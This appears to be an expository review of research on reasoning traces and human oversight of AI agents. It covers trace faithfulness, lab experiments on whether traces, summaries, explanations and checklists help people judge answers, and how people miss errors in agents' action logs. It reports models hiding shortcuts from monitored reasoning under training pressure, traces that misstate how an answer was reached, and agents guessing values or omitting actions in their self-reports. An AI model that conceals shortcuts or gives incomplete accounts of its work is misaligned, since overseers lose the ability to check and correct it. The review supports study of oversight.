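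The end of a trace may be especially hard to interpret. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, and that the later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping the model at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. A reader who sees several paragraphs of double-checking might conclude that the answer was carefully tested. Some of the double-checking may have been real, since confirming a correct answer also leaves it unchanged, but the text doesn't show which parts could have changed the answer.

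### Easy to read and faithful are different things

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared four kinds of reasoning for questions about which events happened at the same time: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, short summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct step-by-step solutions generated by an algorithm. Another AI model wrote the summaries and explanations.

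The researchers first trained four small models on each kind of text. Three of the four models were most accurate after training on the raw traces. The researchers then asked people to rate the texts out of 5, with 25 people rating each kind.

| Rating out of 5 | Raw traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Algorithm's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
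| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The raw traces were the most useful for training and the hardest to read. They were also much longer than the summaries, which the researchers had asked the AI to keep under 100 words, so the result doesn't show that being hard to read made the traces useful.

People rated the summaries as having fewer missing steps than the full traces, although the summaries necessarily left out most of the text. This question seems to have measured how complete the text felt, though Bhambri and colleagues count it as a measure of faithfulness. The algorithm's solutions also scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though they didn't come from a model's reasoning.

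Most users of commercial products, who see a summary at best, may therefore feel that they have seen all of the reasoning.

### Are traces still worth reading?

Kambhampati and colleagues think people should stop treating a model's written reasoning as its thoughts. DeepSeek had drawn attention to an "aha moment" in which its model seemed to realise something, but they think the word "aha" doesn't show a realisation, because the only change before the model's next step is one more token in the text. They object to users treating the text as evidence of what happens inside the model, but not to researchers studying how it helps the model.

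Some experiments show that written reasoning can help a model even when the words aren't meaningful. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without reducing its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace written reasoning. These results don't establish that the words are meaningless when a current model works through a difficult problem in English.

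Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that anyone could read the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution to a famous geometry problem. But OpenAI had published a summary, which two experts rewrote with the help of another AI model, so outside readers can't use it to check his claim.

Barez, Wu and colleagues take a more moderate position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They agree that traces often misrepresent how a model works. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without noting the correction. The final answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. They also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret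 models. They still recommend using traces to communicate, find bugs and let experts check the work, but advise verifying them by other means before relying on them as explanations.

The evidence fits this position best. A trace is more informative when it mentions a problem than when it doesn't. Before the penalty in Google's training run took effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so anyone who dismissed the text as meaningless would have missed them. By the end, it left out more than a third, so a trace with no sign of a shortcut was weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one. Traces may also be more reliable on hard problems. Du and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task. In many of the hint experiments, the models didn't need it.

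A trace can also be useful as an argument, whether or not it describes what the model did. If it shows the working for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, and the result is 30, a reader can check each calculation. This would show that the answer is right, but not how the model found it. Whether people judge answers better when they see the reasoning is a separate question.

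If the agent wrote in its trace that it couldn't find a youth price and would estimate one, the family buying aquarium passes would have good reason to doubt the total. If the agent used a youth price without giving a source, the family would have to look for that price on the aquarium's website.

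## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge the answer?

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that people mainly use written reasoning to check a model's output and decide how far to trust it. The reasoning can serve as an argument for the answer even if it is a poor record of what the model did, but models also write fluent arguments for wrong answers.

Two experiments from May 2026 compared people who saw a full reasoning trace with people who saw only the answer. People with the trace did worse in one experiment and seem to have done better in the other, although the second experiment's stated conclusion was that traces mislead.

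### Ten questions from a law-school test

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, 559 people answered ten LSAT-style logic questions with an AI chat beside them. One question quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was most like it. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI got exactly five of the ten right.

One group saw only the AI's answers. A second saw a short summary of the AI's reasoning and then the answer. A third saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

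| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, answer behind a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average length of session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

All three groups thought they had about eight questions right. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more, and neither scored better.

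The low score with full traces is hard to interpret because that group also used a different model. The other two groups used GPT-5, but its full traces aren't available, so the researchers gave this group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model whose full traces are. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but the smaller one may have been worse at answering participants' follow-up questions. The button was another difference, since participants who didn't press it had to work out the AI's answer from the trace.

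Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people a chance to think before they saw the answer, and that the harm from full traces may be larger than they measured. Their argument depends on people having used that chance, but about 35% of the group described relying on the AI for their answers with little evaluation of their own.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5, and more relevant to most users of commercial products. The scores differed by only 0.07 of a question. Given the spread of scores, a summary probably does something between lowering the score by 0.4 of a question and raising it by 0.2, so a large benefit on questions like these is unlikely.

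People also rated their confidence in each of their answers from 0 to 100. On average they were only five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which treats each rating as a forecast and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. The average scores were 0.289 with answers only, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces. All three are worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by rating every answer at 50.

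The researchers reported how many questions people got right, but not how often they accepted the AI's right and wrong answers. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, summaries may have made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong, without changing their scores.

### The "false trust" experiment

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did measure the two kinds of acceptance separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems but knew enough to follow some of the working. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether its answer was right.

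The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, one saw the answer and R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. Someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust rate of 40%. In this experiment, accepting every answer would give a rate of 50%, and tossing a coin would give the same rate on average. The rate doesn't count correct answers that people rejected.

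| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

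In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a full trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones, so the trace must have given them some information about which answers were right. False trust was highest in the answer-only group. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

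The researchers attribute the high rate in the answer-only group to its members' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with arguments for and against than with the answer alone. The same was true of summaries, by a smaller margin, though the researchers write that it was true only of arguments for and against.

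The results support the more cautious part of the conclusion. People who read full traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and one-sided explanations raised that share slightly. The traces seem to have reassured people about good answers without helping them notice bad ones.

These differences are all uncertain because each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements. If those judgements are treated as independent, the 15-point advantage in discrimination of full traces over bare answers has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The difference between full traces and arguments for and against is far too small to distinguish from chance.

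People told right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with those two formats. But with arguments on both sides, they accepted both right and wrong answers less often than with a trace, by about seven percentage points in each case, as one would expect when the text always includes a case against the answer. If the AI were right 80 times in 100 and people behaved the same way, readers of traces would judge about 69 of the 100 answers correctly and readers of two-sided arguments about 65. The two-sided version would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did at least four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

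Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The benefit of an explanation seems to depend heavily on what they said.

| Correct judgements | "I know it" | "I might solve it with time" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
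| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution had to write down their own answer first, and could then compare it with the AI's. They did best when they saw only the AI's answer, but everyone else did worst in that case because they had no way to judge it.

The first column is the least reliable in the table because few people claimed to know a solution; 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 out of 13. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who are unsure of themselves. Those arguments did best among people who thought they might solve the problem, but full traces did slightly better among people who couldn't.

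### Reasons for facts that people don't know

Readers could partly follow the working shown for the exam problems, but they have less reasoning to follow in an explanation of a plain fact, which consists mostly of other facts.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI supplied the answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation of about a paragraph, three links to sources, or both. The researchers generated the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend.

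| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination was negative in the first two rows because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually sounded more likely.

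Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. People also rated the explanations of right and wrong answers as equally good justifications, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Although the explanations did not clearly help people judge the answers, they made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong. That share fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one.

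Links to sources had a better effect, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. People chose whether to click, so this difference may be because more careful people clicked more.

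The links were also unusually good. They generally led to accurate pages, so a reader who followed one from a wrong answer could find the evidence against it. Readers who visited the sources still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that the country holds more than two-thirds of the continent's people, but also gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about the questions may explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, it is modest for a mistake that simple arithmetic can reveal.

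Steyvers and colleagues isolated the effect of length more directly. Besides the bare statements and long rationales already described, they tested short explanations of roughly 24 to 34 words. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the short explanation was one sentence on why the carts must then have the same velocity. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long explanations, but length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

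Changing how certain the model sounded did help. The researchers selected the cases in which the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", happened to match the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers were no more accurate, though. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people followed the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on those same questions. They could learn from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but they still didn't know the right one.

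### Finding a mistake in the steps

To use reasoning as evidence, a reader has to notice when a step is bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture and description of one social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or adding an invented detail.

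| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and fabrications, and trusted the system less when they did. Missing steps were much harder to catch, probably because an omission leaves no wrong statement to notice. People who overlooked an error of any kind agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read reasoning without errors. These detection rates may well be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

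Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 examine unaltered reasoning from six models, and it reported missing steps in 56% to 68% of cases. Some of those omissions must be harmless, since nobody writes down every step, and the researchers acknowledge that their participants may have thought some gaps too obvious to mention. But a reader can't easily tell a harmless gap from a serious one. If an agent totaled the aquarium tickets but left out of its reasoning that it had guessed the youth price, the reasoning would have the kind of flaw that people in this experiment usually missed.

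People also reported errors more often when the reasoning sounded tentative, in 50% of cases with words like "perhaps" and 41% with words like "clearly". Park and colleagues interpret this as confident language suppressing scrutiny. However, these figures appear to include false alarms about intact reasoning. Their average is 46%, which is close to the average for all four rows of the table and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report errors, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

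Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust (0.82), and people who agreed more reported fewer errors. Perhaps people examine reasoning less closely when it supports the conclusion they want. But finding a mistake may also have made them stop agreeing, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't show that agreement reduced attention.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of the reasoning makes mistakes easier to find. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors, then chose the format they liked best.

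| Format | Overall favourite of | Planted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then its execution | 13 people | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 people | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 people | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then filled in | 7 people | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 3 people | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Most common of five attempts | nobody | 73.2% | 12.5% |

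People's favourite format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for locating errors, while plain steps were the best. Lim and colleagues present this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them. The difference in locating errors is large enough to take seriously, but the two formats were only two votes apart in preference. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more people named plain steps than any other format, which matches the results for locating errors.

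The paper also emphasizes the false alarms, which are weaker evidence. Each participant judged each format once in this task, sometimes with an error and sometimes without, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is about three people. The formats also weren't tested in quite the same way, because for the factual questions the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two of the six formats, the smaller questions and the template.

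Participants also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for willingness to rely on the reasoning. In this experiment, the format people found easiest to read was also the easiest to check, contrary to what the studies of longer and more polished explanations would suggest. But the problems had only about four steps each, and every planted error was in the text, whereas an agent that works for an hour takes many more steps and can make errors that its text doesn't show.

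### Why the results differ

Much of the variation probably comes from what the reader could check. A reader who knows some algebra can follow part of a solution to a physics problem and notice when it goes wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, and a reader who doesn't know can't check a paragraph that only asserts an answer. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer.

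The law-school questions fit this idea less well. People should be able to check a summary of the AI's reasoning using only what is on the screen, but doing so takes about as much work as answering the question, and people who could do that work had little need for the summary. In the exam study, explanations likewise seemed to help people who could not already solve the problem. Fernandes and colleagues suggest testing the idea properly by using one task and varying only whether a calculator or a quick search could settle the answer.

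A study's results also depend on how often its AI is right. The Fernandes, Palod and Kim studies all set this at half the time. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations would have raised their correct judgements from 63% to 72%, and Kim and colleagues might have reported a success. With Theta right 50% of the time, the same behaviour gives a rise from 44.5% to 47.7%. Similarly, false trust among readers of full traces would have dropped from 42% to 15% if R1 had been right 80% of the time, even with no improvement in anyone's judgement.

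Length has at least two effects, which can work against each other. More text makes people more confident, as Steyvers and colleagues showed, but a full trace can also contain hesitations and abandoned attempts that a polished account leaves out. In the exam study, people said in only 56.5% of cases that full traces helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, the lowest figure for any format. The figure for one-sided explanations was 83.0%, even though these played no part in producing the answer. Yet people with full traces were at least as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

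People may have taken a messy trace as a sign that the answer was wrong. They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. This was a poor guide, because Palod and colleagues' figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces rated helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the others. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

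Long traces also take effort to read. In the law-school experiment, 19 of the 183 people with full traces complained that the traces were too long or confusing, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down". Some asked for a shorter version, in effect making their own summaries.

The order of the reasoning and the answer may also matter. Readers who see the answer first can easily treat the reasoning as justification for it, whereas those who read the reasoning first have a chance to reach a different conclusion. Earlier experiments, such as the one on flat prices, suggest that people resist bad advice better after forming their own view. The law-school experiment included a button that hid the AI's answer so that participants could do this.

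Briefly withholding the answer doesn't seem to be enough to make people work one out for themselves. When describing what they did, 21% of the people whose answer was hidden at first said they had reached a conclusion before comparing it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% of those who saw a summary and the answer together. The two groups used different models and read texts of very different lengths, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from putting the reasoning first.

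## What do people miss when they check an agent's action log?

An agent's action log can cover dozens of actions on web pages the reader has never opened, whereas someone judging an AI's answer to a logic question has only one argument to read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, to find out what people overlook in these logs and whether a better display would help.

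Each study had twelve participants, all employees of one large technology company with some experience of agents. Samples this small can't give precise percentages, and people outside the industry may check differently. The studies are more useful for showing which errors people missed and what they said when they accepted them.

### A guessed price

In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and working out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save. They could edit the agent's plan, watch its browser live or take over the browser.

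Of the attempts that finished, one of nine went wrong on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipes task and ten of twelve on the aquarium task.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Because the family would visit four times, a $5 error in one child's ticket price would change the saving by $20. Three of the six people affected noticed the estimate, but none of those three got the right answer.

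The total also depended on choices that few people saw the agent make. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so strict marking doesn't explain the ten failures.

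In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The text listed three items but the cart held two, and the participant believed the text. The interface also showed the agent's browser, so the participant could have checked the cart.

Most participants found the log too long or repetitive. Many looked at the final answer first and opened the details only if something seemed off. People can catch an absurd total this way, but they have no reason to look further when the agent guesses a plausible price for a child's ticket. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

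One participant accepted an error deliberately, knowing that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but thinking that was probably good enough.

### A process that looks reasonable

Summarising is an obvious remedy for a record that is too long, and in the second study the researchers tried three kinds of summary, all made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met, and included the assumptions behind the answer. The full record stayed available beside each summary.

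Participants judged the results of finished tasks. Each kind of summary came with two wrong results and one right one.

| | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking of the three summary designs is weak evidence. The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best and worst summaries. Each summary also had its own tasks, and some may have been easier to judge. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both wrong results shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

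The reasons people gave for accepting a wrong result are more informative. Six of the twelve explained at least once that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. Others cited the presence of evidence. One participant saw the information they would have relied on themselves and wrongly concluded that the answer was right.

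Participants sometimes found a mistake by looking at the process. In one task, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. One participant noticed that it had never read individual reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child. A flowchart shows this kind of gap in a plan well, but it is much less likely to reveal that the agent carried out a planned step badly.

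People also struggled when they couldn't see the agent's process. Some found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and participants returned to the full record eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. That extra reading may have helped them catch errors and may also explain why the specification took longest.

### A checklist that made people surer

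For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the agent's ordinary display. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether it had, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants judged four results with the ordinary display and four with the checklist. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The published percentages and averages imply the counts in this table.

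| | Ordinary display | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |

People caught the same number of wrong results with the checklist as without it. Accuracy rose slightly because, with the checklist, people accepted two correct results that they had rejected with the ordinary display.

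The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong result were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a right one. They apparently had some sense that something was wrong, and in everyday use that doubt might have led them to look again. With the checklist, people were about equally confident whether the result they accepted was right or wrong.

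When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the checklist, down from 271, but the confidence intervals for this and for the change in accuracy both include no effect. The effect on people's confidence in results they wrongly accepted was large (a Hedges' g of 0.85), but its interval runs from roughly zero to 1.88. Only 11 such judgements were available for each display, and some came from the same person.

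The researchers also designed the checklist to repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent falsely recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick for it. This made the test hard but fair, because software that builds a checklist from an agent's own account could easily copy its errors. A checklist from an independent and accurate checker might do better, and some newer log displays have helped people.

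Participants could use a browser freely, which may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Many did the task themselves, which they could do equally well with either display. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so people at home may catch fewer errors than the 13 in 24 caught in this study.

### Good plans with one bad step

A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result because an agent can fail at any step. Suppose a task needs 60 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all 60 right only about 55% of the time, and its plan will look the same whether it succeeds or fails.

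He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, measured how far people trust such plans. Their 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, including setting alarms, exchanging currency and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It wrote a numbered plan for each task and carried it out one step at a time. Three of its six plans had flaws.

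Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers gave them credit for trusting a perfect plan or distrusting a flawed one, and the average score was 50%. Trusting all six original plans would have earned the same score. Among the 63 people who could not change the plan or how the assistant carried it out, an average of 87% trusted the perfect plans and 86% trusted the flawed ones. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

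These scores are harder to interpret than they look, because the quality of a plan didn't always match the result. In the same group, the flawed plan for paying off a credit card still led to a correct result 78% of the time, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The written plan for the Japan trip had no flaws, but the assistant then usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and only 6% of the results were correct.

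The currency task is a clearer case. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so one exchange never took place. In the group that couldn't intervene, 89% trusted the plan. After the assistant carried it out, 52% still trusted the result, which was wrong every time. People had learned in a tutorial that each step became a single action, but anyone who forgot this would have seen nothing wrong with the plan.

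Across all groups, He and colleagues counted 717 cases in which the assistant started with a top-quality plan. It still got 235 wrong, about a third. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In almost all the others, it failed to produce a usable action at some step.

Small slips of this kind take a long time to find, even when people know they are there. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people studied screen recordings of web agents that had failed. One agent had tried to add adults to a hotel booking with the plus button for children. Another had picked a return flight when the user wanted a one-way ticket. Participants paused and replayed the recordings, and spent an average of about five minutes per task looking for the problems. All of them found some, but they often weren't sure of the cause.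 One couldn't tell whether the agent had clicked in the wrong place or the website had a fault.

People in the third Magentic-UI study had that long to make a whole judgement, and they didn't know whether there was an error to find.

### What the agent didn't look for

Some errors don't appear in any step. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although the heading was visible on the page. An accurate record of its actions could still give no sign of the missing recipes. Someone would have to notice the heading in a screenshot and ask why the agent had ignored it.

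In five of the ten different wrong results that participants saw in the second and third studies, the agent had also left out something that belonged in the answer or reported that nothing existed. For example, it concluded that no film starring Isabelle Adjani met a set of conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To check an answer like that, a reader has to search for the film, which is the job they had given to the agent.

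In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers of written reasoning had similar trouble with missing steps. An agent's closing message leaves out even more than its log does. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it mentions few of the logged actions.

People tend to check whatever is easy to check in the record. In the third Magentic-UI study, nine of the twelve participants checked parts such as the arithmetic, and several compared the text with the screenshots. These checks are sensible, but they would not reveal a missing film or a better source. One participant said they were "sort of trusting the model is doing this complete search" because they could check only individual facts.

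Listing the agent's assumptions may help, because each one reminds the reader that there was an alternative. Half of the people in the second study praised this part of the specification, and two used it to find errors. One also valued it for showing what the agent had failed to find, which the other summaries didn't show.

Some assumptions are hard to spot because they come from the layout of a website. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it used the website of the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed that they lived elsewhere when it used the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box. The family could easily miss that the agent had made an assumption if they read only one of the logs.

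### The reassurance of a passed check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence. One participant complained that the display never indicated any uncertainty and that the tick made it seem "100% confident". The researchers didn't test the checklist without ticks, so the links, the highlighted text or the tidy layout could also have been responsible.

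A larger experiment with programmers found similar confidence in work that had passed a check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions stated that these checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

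Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who fixed the defect were hardly more confident than people who didn't.

When a check failed, a comment explained the problem, and participants readily recognised that the code was faulty. But every hidden defect came with a passed check, so the experiment can't show how much of the participants' confidence came from the pass itself. Some participants may have missed the defect because they couldn't read the code well enough. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

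How thorough people felt was a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than how confident they felt. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 where they missed it, but some of that time must have gone on the repair.

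Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but a result based on 11 cases needs to be replicated. If it is, that would be a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because most of its tasks will end without a visible failure.

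### Stepping in while the agent works

All of these difficulties arise when people check an agent's work after it is done or nearly done. People could instead supervise the agent while it works, by approving its plan or each of its actions.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, with 48 people on live websites. The division of work more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they could correct one they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised through a plan, but people's success at stepping in didn't improve as much. Participants didn't rate any one arrangement best on every measure.

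A good plan can therefore prevent mistakes without making people better at catching those that remain. Interviews and comments from Chen and colleagues' participants suggest one reason. People had a button to stop the agent, but they also had to recognise when a decision was needed.

Both kinds of supervision had mixed results with the simulated assistant. Approving or correcting each action raised the share of correct Japan trips from 6% to 23%, because people could reject the unsuitable itinerary. Editing the plan fixed a few of the currency exchanges but spoiled some plans that had been good. Among people who left the execution to the assistant, correct results for the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. Neither kind of supervision made people better at knowing which plans or results to trust.

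It did make them less confident, whereas the Magentic-UI checklist made people more confident. Perhaps having to write or correct a step reminds people of what they don't know, as having to explain how a zip works does. The two studies differed in too many other ways to tell whether this is the reason.

The two people who noticed the agent's assumption about where the aquarium family lived did so while the agent was still working. The agent had asked one of them, and the other happened to be watching the browser at the right moment. Asking seems more dependable, although the researchers expect that asking about every such choice would soon tire people. Both participants then told the agent to use the prices for Washington residents, but it failed to do so for either.

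## How much of its work does an agent's own summary report?

Many developers who find an action log too long read the agent's closing message, or self-report, instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the logged work appears in these self-reports, using 5,851 sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the results mostly describe one product.

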